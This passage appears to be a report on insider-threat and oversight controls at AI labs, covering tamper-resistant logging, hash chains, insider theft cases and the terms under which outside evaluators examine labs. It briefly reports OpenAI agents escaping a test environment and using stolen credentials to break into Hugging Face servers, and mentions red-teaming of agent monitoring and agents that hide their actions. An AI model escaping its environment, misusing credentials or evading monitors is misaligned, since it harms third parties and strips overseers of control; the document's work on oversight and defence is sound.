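| Change to a model | The author, reviewer and deployer, with the text before and after | Who changed the model's behavior |
| Change to logging | The old setting, the new setting and who changed it | Who caused a gap in the other records |

The model's answers are as important to log as the requests. If Farid asks how to grow a dangerous virus and the model refuses, the lab needs to ask him why he wanted to know. If the model gives him a full protocol, the lab may have an emergency. The log entry should also show which safeguards were on, because an investigator will want to know whether Farid deliberately chose a version that wouldn't refuse.

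Storage costs are a poor reason to log less. If each of 5,000 employees, together with their agents, exchanged a million words a day with the lab's models, the text would take up about 30 gigabytes a day, or 11 terabytes a year. That is little for a company that stores many copies of terabyte-sized models.

### Nickolas Sharp at Ubiquiti

Changes to logging are easy to overlook, and one insider used them to hide data theft. Nickolas Sharp was a senior developer at Ubiquiti, a New York company that makes wireless equipment, and administered its Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud account. In December 2020, while interviewing for a job elsewhere, he used his access to download gigabytes of confidential data. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison* (2023), he altered the company's log retention policies to hide the downloads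 and renamed session files to make coworkers look responsible. He set certain AWS logs to expire after one day, according to court documents quoted by Slashdot.

Ubiquiti then put Sharp on the team responding to the theft. It did not know he was the thief, according to The Record's *Former Ubiquiti employee charged with hacking and extorting company*. In January 2021, while on that team, he sent Ubiquiti an anonymous demand for 50 Bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million. The company refused to pay, and he published some of the files. After FBI agents searched his home in March, he posed as a whistleblower and told reporters that an unknown hacker had broken in. Ubiquiti's share price fell about 20% after the stories appeared, a loss of more than $4 billion in market value.

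Sharp pleaded guilty in February 2023 to damaging a protected computer, wire fraud and lying to the FBI. On May 10, 2023, a federal judge in New York sentenced him to six years in prison and ordered him to pay $1,590,487 in restitution.

The evidence that identified Sharp included records he couldn't edit. He had hidden his internet address with a VPN, a service that routes traffic through other machines, but an internet outage at his home briefly exposed his real address during the theft. He had also bought the VPN subscription through PayPal five months earlier, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data* (2021). A lab can't count on a similar outage to expose a thief.

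### Putting the log out of an administrator's reach

As a cloud administrator, Sharp could both take the data and change the record of who took it. A lab can separate these powers by sending every log entry, within seconds, to a storage account that has its own administrators and its own login system. If the storage account shared the lab's main login system, anyone who could reset Dmitri's login could delete the log. Boris's machines should be able to add entries to the log but not read, change or delete them.

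That leaves Dmitri, who runs the log system. Write-once storage limits what he can do, because it accepts new entries but blocks changes to old ones and their deletion until a fixed date. Cloud providers offer this in software, and the lab should choose a setting that even its most senior administrator can't override. It should also check who can close the storage account, since closing it may destroy everything in it.

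Each log entry should also be assigned a deletion date when it is logged, which administrators can postpone but not bring forward. Under this rule, a one-day retention policy like Sharp's would not have changed the deletion date of any existing entry.

NIST lets each organization choose how long to keep its logs. Insider thefts can stay hidden for years, so one year is probably too short. Google discovered Ding's first uploads at least 19 months after he made them. Peter Williams, an executive who sold his company's hacking tools, had been stealing for about 30 months when his employer learned of a leak. Records of access grants, credential use and changes take up little space, and a lab could reasonably keep them for five years. The full text of queries is more sensitive. Keeping it for a year may be enough for ordinary models, with a longer period for restricted ones, provided an investigator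 can stop the deletion of anything relevant to an open case.

An insider who can't delete log entries may try to stop them from being written. NIST therefore requires an alert to named people when logging fails. To detect failures simply, every machine can send a "still working" record each minute and number its entries in order. The log system raises an alarm if a minute passes without a record or a number is missing. The alarm should go to Elif as well as Dmitri, because Dmitri could otherwise ignore a failure he had caused. One of NIST's optional measures shuts a system down when its logging fails. That would be excessive for a chatbot with millions of users, but a helpful-only model with 20 users can stop answering until the log works again.

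These alarms only detect when an existing log stops, so they miss logs that never started. Anthropic's contractor platforms ran for almost a year with the recording of flagged conversations switched off, and no alarm would have been set to check for records from them. To find such cases, a lab has to regularly compare its list of running models with its list of log sources. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), a review published in October by the evaluation group METR, found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked that claim.

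### NIST control AU-9

Many of these protections appear in AU-9, the log-protection control in NIST's catalog. The basic control requires an organization to guard its logs and logging tools against unauthorized access, modification and deletion, and to alert someone when it detects any of these. Seven optional enhancements add specific measures. FedRAMP requires cloud services to implement some of these enhancements, depending on the service's class, and Class D has the most requirements.

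| Enhancement | What it adds | FedRAMP classes that require it |
|---|---|---|
| AU-9(1) | Hardware that can write each record only once | None |
| AU-9(2) | Storage on a physically different system | D |
| AU-9(3) | Cryptographic protection against tampering | D |
| AU-9(4) | Only a chosen subset of administrators can manage logging | C and D |
| AU-9(5) | Two people must approve moving or deleting records | None |
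| AU-9(6) | Chosen users can read records but not change them | None |
| AU-9(7) | Storage on a machine with a different operating system | None |

AU-9(4) is the enhancement closest to Sharp's case. NIST explains that administrators who are audited by a system they run may be able to block the audit or change its records, so it recommends separating audit privileges from other privileges. A lab that followed this advice would give Boris no power over logging.

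AU-9(5) covers Dmitri's case. A cloud service can meet FedRAMP's strictest class without it, so one log administrator might still be able to delete records alone. Some agencies go further than FedRAMP. The U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) Audit and Accountability (AU) Standard* (2025), for example, includes both AU-9(5) and AU-9(6).

A lab could adopt AU-9(5) and still be vulnerable to Sharp's method, because the enhancement covers moving and deleting records. Sharp changed a retention setting, and the system then deleted the records. But in the basic control, NIST counts log settings as audit information, so labs have good reason to require two approvals for any change that would shorten retention or turn off a log.

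NIST also suggests rotating the people who give these approvals, to make collusion harder, and exempts immediate responses that protect public or environmental safety. A lab will rarely need that exemption for a log. If an entry contains a working storage credential or instructions for a weapon, one person can block access to it immediately, and two people can decide later whether to delete it.

### Chained hashes

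The cryptographic protection in AU-9(3) can reveal tampering that the other measures failed to prevent. The usual method relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a number of fixed length. The same text always gives the same number, and even a small edit gives a very different one. In a hash chain, each entry's value depends on all the entries before it. *Accountability of Things*, a design for logs on smart devices, uses this formula:

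hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(eᵢ))

Here eᵢ is entry number i, H is the hash function, ‖ means "joined to", and hᵢ is the chain value after that entry. The first entry uses a random starting value, h₀.

In a toy version, suppose the initial chain value, h₀, is 14 and each entry already has a short hash. We get the next chain value by adding the entry's hash to the previous chain value, squaring the sum and keeping the last two digits.

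| Entry | Its own hash | Calculation | Chain value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Farid queries a restricted model | 3 | (14 + 3)² = 289 | 89 |
| 2. Boris copies the weights | 40 | (89 + 40)² = 16,641 | 41 |
| 3. Elif closes an alert | 2 | (41 + 2)² = 1,849 | 49 |

Boris now changes the second entry to "Boris copies a test file", which has a hash of 5. The second chain value becomes 36, the last two digits of (89 + 5)² = 8,836, and the third becomes 44, from (36 + 2)² = 1,444. Anyone who kept the original final value of 49 can see that someone has altered the log. With only two digits, Boris could soon find a false entry that also gives 49. Real hash functions produce numbers with more than 70 digits and are designed to make such a search hopeless.

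The chain offers little protection if Boris also controls the place where the lab keeps the final value. He can recalculate everything after his edit and replace 49 with 44. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for genetic designs, says its own chain has this weakness because the same administrator controls both the log and the program that checks it. Boris could also delete the third entry, since the first two form a valid shorter chain. Having a second party hold the latest chain value and the number of entries solves both problems.

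The lab then has to decide how often to send the second party a new value. If it sends one every hour, an insider has up to an hour to rewrite recent entries unnoticed. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for controlling robots, suggests sending one after every privileged action in high-risk settings and at the end of each task in low-risk ones. A lab could send a value after each export of weights and every few minutes otherwise. The second party could be an outside auditor, because the values reveal almost nothing about the entries. In the smart-device design from *Accountability of Things* (2023), the outsider receives only hashes and timestamps but can still check that nobody altered a batch of entries before it arrived.

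In an older method by Schneier and Kelsey, described in *EmLog* (2017), the logging machine attaches to each entry a tag that nobody can compute without a secret key. The machine then replaces the key with the key's hash. If it also erases the old key, an intruder who takes over the machine finds only the current one, so he can forge new entries but not old ones. A trusted verifier keeps the first key and can recompute every later key to check the tags. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) uses a similar arrangement, in which the auditor and the logging system start with a shared secret.

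Whoever holds the first key can compute valid tags for a completely false log, so that person must not be able to write to the log storage. At the hypothetical lab, Ines could hold the key while Dmitri runs the log.

Cloud providers offer some of this protection. AWS, for example, issues digests that let customers check whether activity logs have been altered. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which proposes a tamper-evident log for AI agents, argues that the customer still has to trust AWS. That trust is acceptable when the suspect works for the AI developer, but not when the suspect is one of the cloud provider's technicians.

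A hash chain can't restore what someone deleted, so the lab also needs a copy of the log elsewhere. The chain also can't show whether an entry was true when the machine wrote it. If Boris does his copying under Carla's login, the chain will preserve an entry that wrongly names Carla.

### Peter Williams at Trenchant

Even an accurate log is of little use if the thief runs the investigation. Trenchant, a subsidiary of the American defense contractor L3Harris, makes exploits for the US government and select allies. Exploits are programs that use software flaws to break into devices. A stolen exploit, like stolen model weights, is a copy that gives whoever obtains it a dangerous capability while the original stays in place.

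Peter Williams had worked for Trenchant or one of its predecessors since 2016 and became Trenchant's general manager in October 2024. From April 2022 to August 2025, he stole at least eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026) says his contracts were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, of which he received $1.3 million.

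The month Williams was promoted, Trenchant learned that a foreign broker had one of its tools, and it opened an internal investigation. Williams oversaw the company investigator who conducted it, according to a court document described in Zetter Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025). The investigation found no compromise of the secure network, except that a former employee had improperly connected an isolated device to the internet.

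In early 2025, Williams told a developer on a video call that the company suspected him of working for another firm, and it later fired him. Colleagues told the developer that he was really suspected of stealing exploits for the Chrome browser. According to Lawfare, the developer said that he was a scapegoat, and that he worked on iPhones and had no access to the Chrome exploits. Zetter Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* (2026) reports that prosecutors said Williams stood by while a subordinate took the blame for what Williams had done.

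The FBI was running its own investigation. In July 2025, Williams told agents that a thief would probably copy code from the secure network onto a phone or an external drive. He had used a portable hard drive himself. In August, the agents confronted him with his contracts, payment receipts and evidence of his anonymous email accounts, and he confessed. He pleaded guilty on October 29, 2025, to two counts of stealing trade secrets. On February 24, 2026, a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison.

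Prosecutors asked for $35 million in restitution, based on Williams's own estimate of the loss from two of the tools. The court ordered him to pay his former employers $10 million on top of an earlier $1.3 million, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay* (2026).

Williams could view all activity and logs on the secure network, but no published account says that he altered them. He may not have needed to, because someone who can read the evidence and supervise the investigator can tell how close the inquiry is and encourage the investigator to look elsewhere. Read access to logs is therefore dangerous when a manager is a suspect, though it is harmless for most managers. An independent investigator might still have missed Williams in 2024, especially if Trenchant kept no record of portable drives, but would have been free to ask what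 he, as general manager, had copied.

### Four jobs in an investigation

A lab can reduce the risk of putting a thief in charge of the investigation by giving four jobs to different people. One person runs the log system and keeps the records intact. Another reads alerts and reports anything suspicious. An investigator from outside the security team collects evidence about a particular person. The head of personnel decides the consequences with a lawyer's advice.

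The separation between Dmitri and Jun is the most important. If one person ran the log and investigated colleagues, they could change the evidence to fit their conclusion, and the accused would have no reliable record to defend themselves with. Jun and Katya should also be separate, because an investigator who has spent three months on a case has a reason to want it to end in a dismissal. The case for separating Elif and Jun is weaker. Elif may be too attached to a suspicion she raised, but she also understands the alert best, so a small lab could let her investigate if someone else reviews the evidence.

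Before choosing an investigator, the lab should list everyone whose account could have been used for the theft and keep all of them out of the inquiry, however senior they are. This rule would have excluded both Sharp and Williams. The list has to be based on people's actual permissions, because one based on the organization chart would have left out Boris.

The rule's drawback is that it excludes the people who understand the affected system best. A cloud administrator is the obvious person to help after a cloud break-in, and most companies would have chosen someone like Sharp. A lab can still use these people for repairs. Once Dmitri has locked a copy of the logs, Boris can rebuild a damaged server while a colleague watches. Boris should not see the evidence or influence where Jun looks, and Jun can take technical questions to an outside firm. Because the exclusion is automatic, nobody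 has to accuse Boris to keep him out of the investigation.

If the list includes an executive, Jun should report to a board member or an outside lawyer whom the executive can't dismiss. Trenchant's parent company could have appointed an investigator who didn't report to Williams.

Katya should also hear from the accused before deciding. The Trenchant developer says Williams never told him why he was dismissed. If someone independent had put the accusation to him, he could have replied that he had no access to the Chrome exploits, and the company could have checked that against its access records.

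### Who may read staff logs

Recording every request and answer creates a sensitive archive. Employees may ask a model about an illness, a dispute with their manager or how to report a safety concern to a regulator, and their work requests contain unpublished research. Anyone who could read the whole archive would know more of the lab's secrets than almost any researcher, and would bypass the compartments that protect those secrets from people like Ding.

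One answer is to log less, and NIST's catalog includes an enhancement that limits the personal information in audit records to what a privacy assessment has identified. This works well for records of credential use, which don't need personal details beyond the user's identity, but badly for queries to a restricted model, because the text of the request may be the only evidence of misuse. For these queries, the lab should keep the full text and tightly restrict who can read it. *AuthGuard-R* recommends encrypting sensitive fields, limiting access by role and keeping only the evidence that an investigation needs.

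Software can do most of the reading. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system for AI agents in which several automated layers come before the human response. The same order works for monitoring staff. A program checks every exchange, and Elif sees only the passages it flags, with a code in place of the employee's name.

Finding out who is behind a code, or reading the rest of that person's queries, should need a separate approval. Suppose the program flags a request about making a virus more transmissible. Jun asks to read that user's exchanges with one model over two weeks and states why. A privacy lawyer who doesn't report to the security team approves the request, and the system shows Jun only those exchanges. If there is an immediate danger, Jun can use emergency access, and the lawyer reviews it the next day.

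The lab also needs to record what the readers do. NIST has an enhancement for logging the search terms people use on personal data. These terms can expose a manager who is looking for a critic. A search for "virus" across a biology team's requests may be routine, but a search for "regulator" or a journalist's name probably isn't. The lawyer should review the searches every month and ask for an explanation of any that don't match an approved request.

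The record of searches should be stored in a different system from the query logs, and neither Elif nor Jun should be able to edit it. The lab can reasonably do without a further log of who reads this record, because a list of searches is short and reveals much less than the conversations themselves. Employees should know that the lab logs their use of models, who can read the logs, and for what purpose. NIST requires organizations that record the content of users' sessions to consult lawyers when they develop and use such recording. If a lab has offices in several countries, the same log may be lawful in one and unlawful in another.

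## Dealing with outside safety evaluators

Everyone who keeps logs or investigates staff at the hypothetical lab is on its payroll. An outside evaluator isn't, so its findings carry more weight with regulators and the public. But the evaluator still gets accounts, documents and contacts through the lab's evaluation liaison.

### What the liaison does

Suppose an outside evaluator wants to test whether the lab's monitoring would detect an AI agent that hides its actions. Lena, the liaison, has five tasks.

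1. She agrees the scope: which models, which questions, how many weeks, and what the evaluator may publish.
2. She arranges accounts. The evaluator's staff become insiders at this point, so each of them needs a named account with an end date.
3. She releases data, such as 20,000 transcripts of agents at work, after someone has removed customers' details.
4. She answers questions, for example about why a week of transcripts is missing.
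5. She receives the findings, has colleagues check them for errors and secrets, and passes them to the people who can fix the problems.

Answering questions is the hardest of these to control, because a phone call, unlike a file, usually leaves no copy that someone can examine later, and a helpful answer often includes something nobody planned to release. A good liaison is also most valuable when answering questions, because evaluators can't ask for a record they don't know exists.

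### Sharing too much and sharing too little

If Lena, the lab's liaison to outside evaluators, both decides what to share and sends it, she can leak secrets without anyone noticing. She might do this without meaning harm, for example by forwarding a design document because it answers an evaluator's question in one page. The evaluator would then hold a secret that the lab never agreed to share. A malicious liaison's leaks would be hard to spot, since sending sensitive files out of the company is part of her job.

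The opposite risk comes from the company. If every account, file and conversation goes through people who report to management, the company can withhold information from the evaluator without openly refusing anything. It might approve a request three days before the work ends, or hand over the transcripts but not the monitor's alerts. The evaluator then publishes a mild report, and readers may conclude that the company is safe.

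Adding approvers reduces leaks but makes it more likely that evaluators will be denied access they need, because any approver can refuse a request. If three approvers each independently refuse one reasonable request in ten, about 27% of reasonable requests fail (1 − 0.9³). That is tolerable for exports of model weights, where a wrong refusal usually causes only delay. But wrongly refusing an evaluator can keep the only outsiders looking for a danger from finding it. The lab therefore needs a check on refusals as well as on releases.

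### Splitting the job four ways

One way to manage both risks is to divide the liaison's job among four people. This design is a proposal rather than an established practice.

| Role | What this person does | What this person must not do |
|---|---|---|
| Marco, scope owner | Agrees the questions, models and dates with the evaluator | Manage the team whose work the evaluator is testing |
| Nadia, release approver | Decides whether a file or topic may leave the lab | Send anything herself |
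| Lena, technical contact | Sends approved files and answers questions | Approve her own releases |
| Oskar, access reviewer | Compares the evaluator's accounts and activity with the agreed scope | Tell Marco what the evaluator is looking at |

The separation between Nadia and Lena does the most to prevent leaks. The restriction on Oskar protects the evaluator. Oskar has to read the evaluator's activity logs to spot a stolen account, but if Marco could see them too, Marco would know which problem the evaluator was close to finding.

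Lena can't ask for approval before every sentence, so she needs a written authorization. Before the work starts, Marco and Nadia sign and date a page that names the evaluator's staff and lists what Lena may discuss freely, what she must ask about first, and what she may not discuss at all. She can then explain on a call how the monitor scores a transcript, but if the evaluator asks about an unreleased model, she messages Nadia first and keeps the reply. When the rules change, Marco and Nadia sign a new page and keep the old one. The signed pages protect both Lena and the lab if someone later questions whether she exceeded her authority.

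Nadia can refuse an evaluator's request on her own, but she has to do so in writing within two working days, and the evaluator gets a copy. If she misses the deadline, the request goes to a board committee. The contract should let the evaluator publish what it asked for and what the lab refused.

The evaluator also needs a channel to the board that none of the four can block or read, such as the direct contact details of a director who doesn't work for the company. Lena should have them too, because she may be the first to realize that the lab is withholding something.

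The design is better at preventing leaks than at preventing the lab from withholding too much from the evaluator. If all four people report to the same executive, they will probably refuse the same things, and directors may not notice because they see little of a lab's daily work. The design also requires a lot of staff for one evaluation. A small lab could let Nadia take over Oskar's job, since neither role sends anything outside the lab, but she would then hold most of the power to restrict the evaluator.

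### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

Marco has to decide how much access is safe to offer. In May 2026, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, proposed a method in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The paper draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts from labs, evaluators, government and elsewhere. It describes a standoff in which developers restrict access because they fear leaks, and evaluators lack the information to do their work.

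The matrix by Hurel and colleagues gives an indicative severity rating to each combination of six types of access and seven security risks. The types of access range from querying a model to accessing the machines that run it, and include access to its internal workings, training data and evaluation data. The developer then chooses controls for the risks that matter. Hurel and colleagues class these controls as technical, procedural or contractual, and assign each to the developer, the evaluator or both.

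Their seven risks can be applied to the hypothetical lab as follows.

| Risk in the matrix | Example with an outside evaluator | Who should prevent or catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | One of the evaluator's staff copies weights provided for inspection | The two people who approve any export |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone trains a rival model on the answers the evaluator collected | Oskar, who can see an unusual volume of queries |
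| Model manipulation | A tester with permission to fine-tune plants a hidden behavior | Henrik, the model owner, who keeps the tested copy out of products |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | A method of defeating the safeguards gets out before the lab can fix it | Nadia, through the terms for publication |
| Accidental exposure | Transcripts include customers' names | Nadia |
| Credential compromise | A thief takes the evaluator's API key | Oskar |
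| Access persistence | An account still works a month after the evaluation ends | Oskar |

The contractors who misused Mythos Preview did so with an API key, so a lab planning an evaluation shouldn't treat credential compromise as a remote possibility.

The matrix can help an evaluator as well as a lab. An evaluator can't easily argue with "security reasons", but if Nadia has to name the type of access and the risk that worries her, the evaluator can offer a control for that risk. For example, if she fears that transcripts will leak, the evaluator's staff could read them on the lab's own machines.

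However, all seven risks are dangers to the developer. None covers a developer that misleads the evaluator or gives it too little information, even though Hurel and colleagues recognize the lack of information as a problem. A lab that used only this matrix would therefore find only reasons to refuse evaluators access. Google supported the project, and frontier labs took part in the workshops, which may partly explain the focus on risks to developers.

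### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for information they needed for a task. OpenAI then let the evaluation group METR examine its internal records. METR investigated for six days with a staff member from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, and published a detailed report in late August.

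NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) says the report revealed the scale of the attack and how far the agents had misbehaved. Its authors called the investigation "brief", and many people in AI safety have since asked for wider access so that outsiders can investigate such incidents thoroughly.

With six days, investigators can't look through everything, so they have to ask which records matter and rely heavily on the technical contact's answers. In this case the contact was Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher. He and two colleagues later wrote that the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies "in real time". If that is right, OpenAI was giving outsiders some of its most sensitive records while still deciding the rules for sharing them.

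### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI told the news agency AFP that day that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the violations included work involving an outside organization that evaluates AI models. A week later, OpenAI said its investigation had found violations of "clear policies" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation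 group. It also shared a memo in which a research leader said OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

Korbak says OpenAI told him in a meeting, but not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He says he was not told which messages were at fault. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

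In Wang's case, OpenAI had given her access to an executive's mailbox for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but IT did not complete the request. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the joint letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni published on October 8, adds that she couldn't remove the access herself. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own without showing whose they were. According to the letter, she accidentally opened one of the executive's sensitive messages, told the executive within minutes and reported the access problem to IT again.

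Balesni was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable by humans, which involved a lot of contact with outsiders. He says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations, and implied he had leaked intellectual property. He denies sharing any. According to the letter, he checked with his managers, understood that senior people supported the work, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

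The letter was addressed to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. Its authors denied leaking a story about models that are harder to monitor to the news site The Information. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

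OpenAI has not said publicly which policies the researchers broke, what information was involved or who received it. METR declined to comment on the firings. OpenAI may have good reasons to withhold some details, such as protecting its former employees' privacy, but without those details outsiders can't tell whether it punished leaks or dissent. No court appears to have examined either account.

OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers describe rules that were still being written. A dated copy of the rules that applied to the METR investigation in August would show which description is more accurate, at least in Korbak's case.

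### Controls that help on either account

Labs can learn from the dispute without knowing who is right. If Korbak had held a signed page listing what he could tell METR, OpenAI could have shown which rule he broke, or he could have shown that he broke none. The page would have been most useful if the rules changed during the work, as the letter describes, because he could have seen what was different in each new version.

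Balesni's case shows the weakness of letting one person both choose what to share and send it. By his own account, he removed the sensitive details himself. He may have judged every document correctly, but as far as the published accounts show, nobody else had approved the final versions. A release approver would have caught a mistake or shared responsibility for the decision.

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute before. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, discussed the 2024 dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who said OpenAI fired him over a document on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He too said he had checked it for sensitive material first. Two such disputes at one company suggest that employees' own judgment of what is sensitive is a poor control, even when they are experts acting in good faith.

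Wang's mailbox access should have had an end date. If it had expired when the recruiting work ended, she could not have opened the message, whether she did so by accident, as she says, or misused the access. A lab should also let people give up delegated access without waiting for IT, and show each mailbox's owner who can read it. If IT hasn't dealt with a removal request within a day, the system can suspend the access until someone does.

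When a lab dismisses an evaluator's technical contact, the evaluator loses the person who knows where the records are. The lab should tell the board's safety committee before it dismisses anyone who deals with an evaluator, and give both the committee and the employee its reasons in writing. It can suspend the person's accounts in the meantime, so a real leaker gains nothing from the delay. It should also name a replacement the day it dismisses the contact. Otherwise a lab could end an awkward inquiry by firing one person, and even a lab with an honest reason for the dismissal would appear to have done that.

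### OpenAI's principles and its first embedded assessments

On September 12, 2026, before the dismissals, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. OpenAI then published four areas it wanted outside assessors to test and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle gives the company time to fix problems that assessors find before the findings are published.

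A delay of this kind is normal in software security. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, usually gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, because publishing sooner could help attackers. The same reason applies to a hole in a lab's monitoring that an insider could exploit. It doesn't apply to a finding that the lab skipped a test, because publishing that helps no attacker. Nadia and the evaluator should therefore agree in advance on a fixed delay that covers only findings someone could use to cause harm.

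OpenAI published the fuller terms on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. The first three evaluate AI models and their safeguards, and Goodfire studies how models work inside. The people who wrote the letter had feared that OpenAI would use their firing to end its work with METR. OpenAI instead chose METR to examine misbehavior in its largest reinforcement learning run so far, and preliminarily agreed to let METR test its monitoring again.

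Their other fear, that access would be much more limited, has more support. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's and Apollo Research's terms are unusually public, so readers can see who controls each step.

| Matter | What the evaluator gets | What OpenAI controls |
|---|---|---|
| Extra access | Transluce can ask for more and will publish what OpenAI declined | The decision on each request |
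| Evaluator's staff | Transluce's staff work on site for six weeks | Approval of each person |
| Conversations | Apollo Research can talk to pre-approved employees and ask for others | The list of approved employees |
| What employees tell Apollo Research | It can publish if OpenAI formally confirms the information, or if it can establish the finding independently | Whether to confirm |
| Redactions | Transluce can say if they meaningfully affected its conclusions | Requests to remove non-public information |
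| Models used only inside OpenAI | Transluce can test at least one | No publication of the results |
| Disputes | Transluce can go directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee | The first stage, through OpenAI's own contact |

The direct route to the committee is the strongest protection in these terms. The committee will also receive Transluce's findings without redactions. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies the devices and workspace. Using OpenAI's devices makes theft harder but could let the company watch the evaluator's work.

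Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months. It treats the right to explain the project's conditions and limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement. This right takes little effort to provide and effectively discourages a company from withholding the information and access evaluators need. OpenAI can refuse to confirm what an employee said, but Apollo Research can then report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

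The ban on publishing results about internal models is a more serious restriction. If Transluce found that an internal model would deceive its users, the board's committee would learn of it, but regulators and the public might not. OpenAI has a fair reason to keep an unreleased model's abilities from competitors, but it could still let Transluce publish a short statement that it had found a serious problem, without naming or describing the model.

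Critics have focused on the evaluators' limited contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to admit them voluntarily, but thought the program fell short of Altman's promise.

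Giving evaluators full access to Slack would be hard to reconcile with least privilege, because employees discuss pay, illness and customers there, along with research unrelated to the evaluation. An evaluator could instead ask for searches on agreed terms. The log keeper would run them so that the team under test can't leave anything out.

A list of approved employees has some value after the October dismissals, because people on it know that they may talk. The fired researchers had asked for that kind of clarity. But if an employee who isn't on the list approaches Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Someone who wants to report that a manager is hiding test results would probably give up at that point.

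### Confidentiality rules and whistleblowers

American law protects some disclosures that a confidentiality agreement would otherwise forbid, but the protection depends heavily on who receives the information. California's SB 53 covers employees of frontier developers whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish these employees for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their own superiors, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem.

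SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures. It protects a safety researcher who tells the attorney general about a dangerous model, but it may not protect one who tells METR the same thing, even if METR is already working on site. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act leaves a similar gap. It gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law, but an employee may be worried about a danger that breaks no law.

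In a 2024 open letter on the "right to warn", current and former employees of AI companies called for an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise. OpenAI was facing criticism at the time for exit agreements that barred former staff from disparaging it, and said it would release them from those terms. SB 53 has since required large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with directors at least every quarter, but this arrangement still lacks the independent organization that the letter called for.

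It is uncertain whether SB 53 would have protected any of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed. They describe working with outsiders and disagreeing openly, but have not said publicly that they reported a danger to the authorities. If such a case reached court, the employee would first have to show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway, which would be much easier to provide if it had given its reasons in writing at the time.

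Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that the firings show the danger of relying on AI companies to regulate themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he has reason to sympathize with the researchers, and his argument partly depends on facts that OpenAI has not disclosed. But he identifies a conflict of interest that exists whichever side's account is right. The company wrote the information rules, investigated the alleged breaches and chose the penalty, while the people it accused worked with the outsiders examining its conduct.

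A lab can close part of the legal gap through its own contracts. It could promise not to punish an employee who honestly reports a safety concern to the evaluator through a protected channel, even if the employee is not on the approved list. The evaluator would pass the concern to the board's committee without naming the employee. Nadia should not see these reports, because she approves releases for management.

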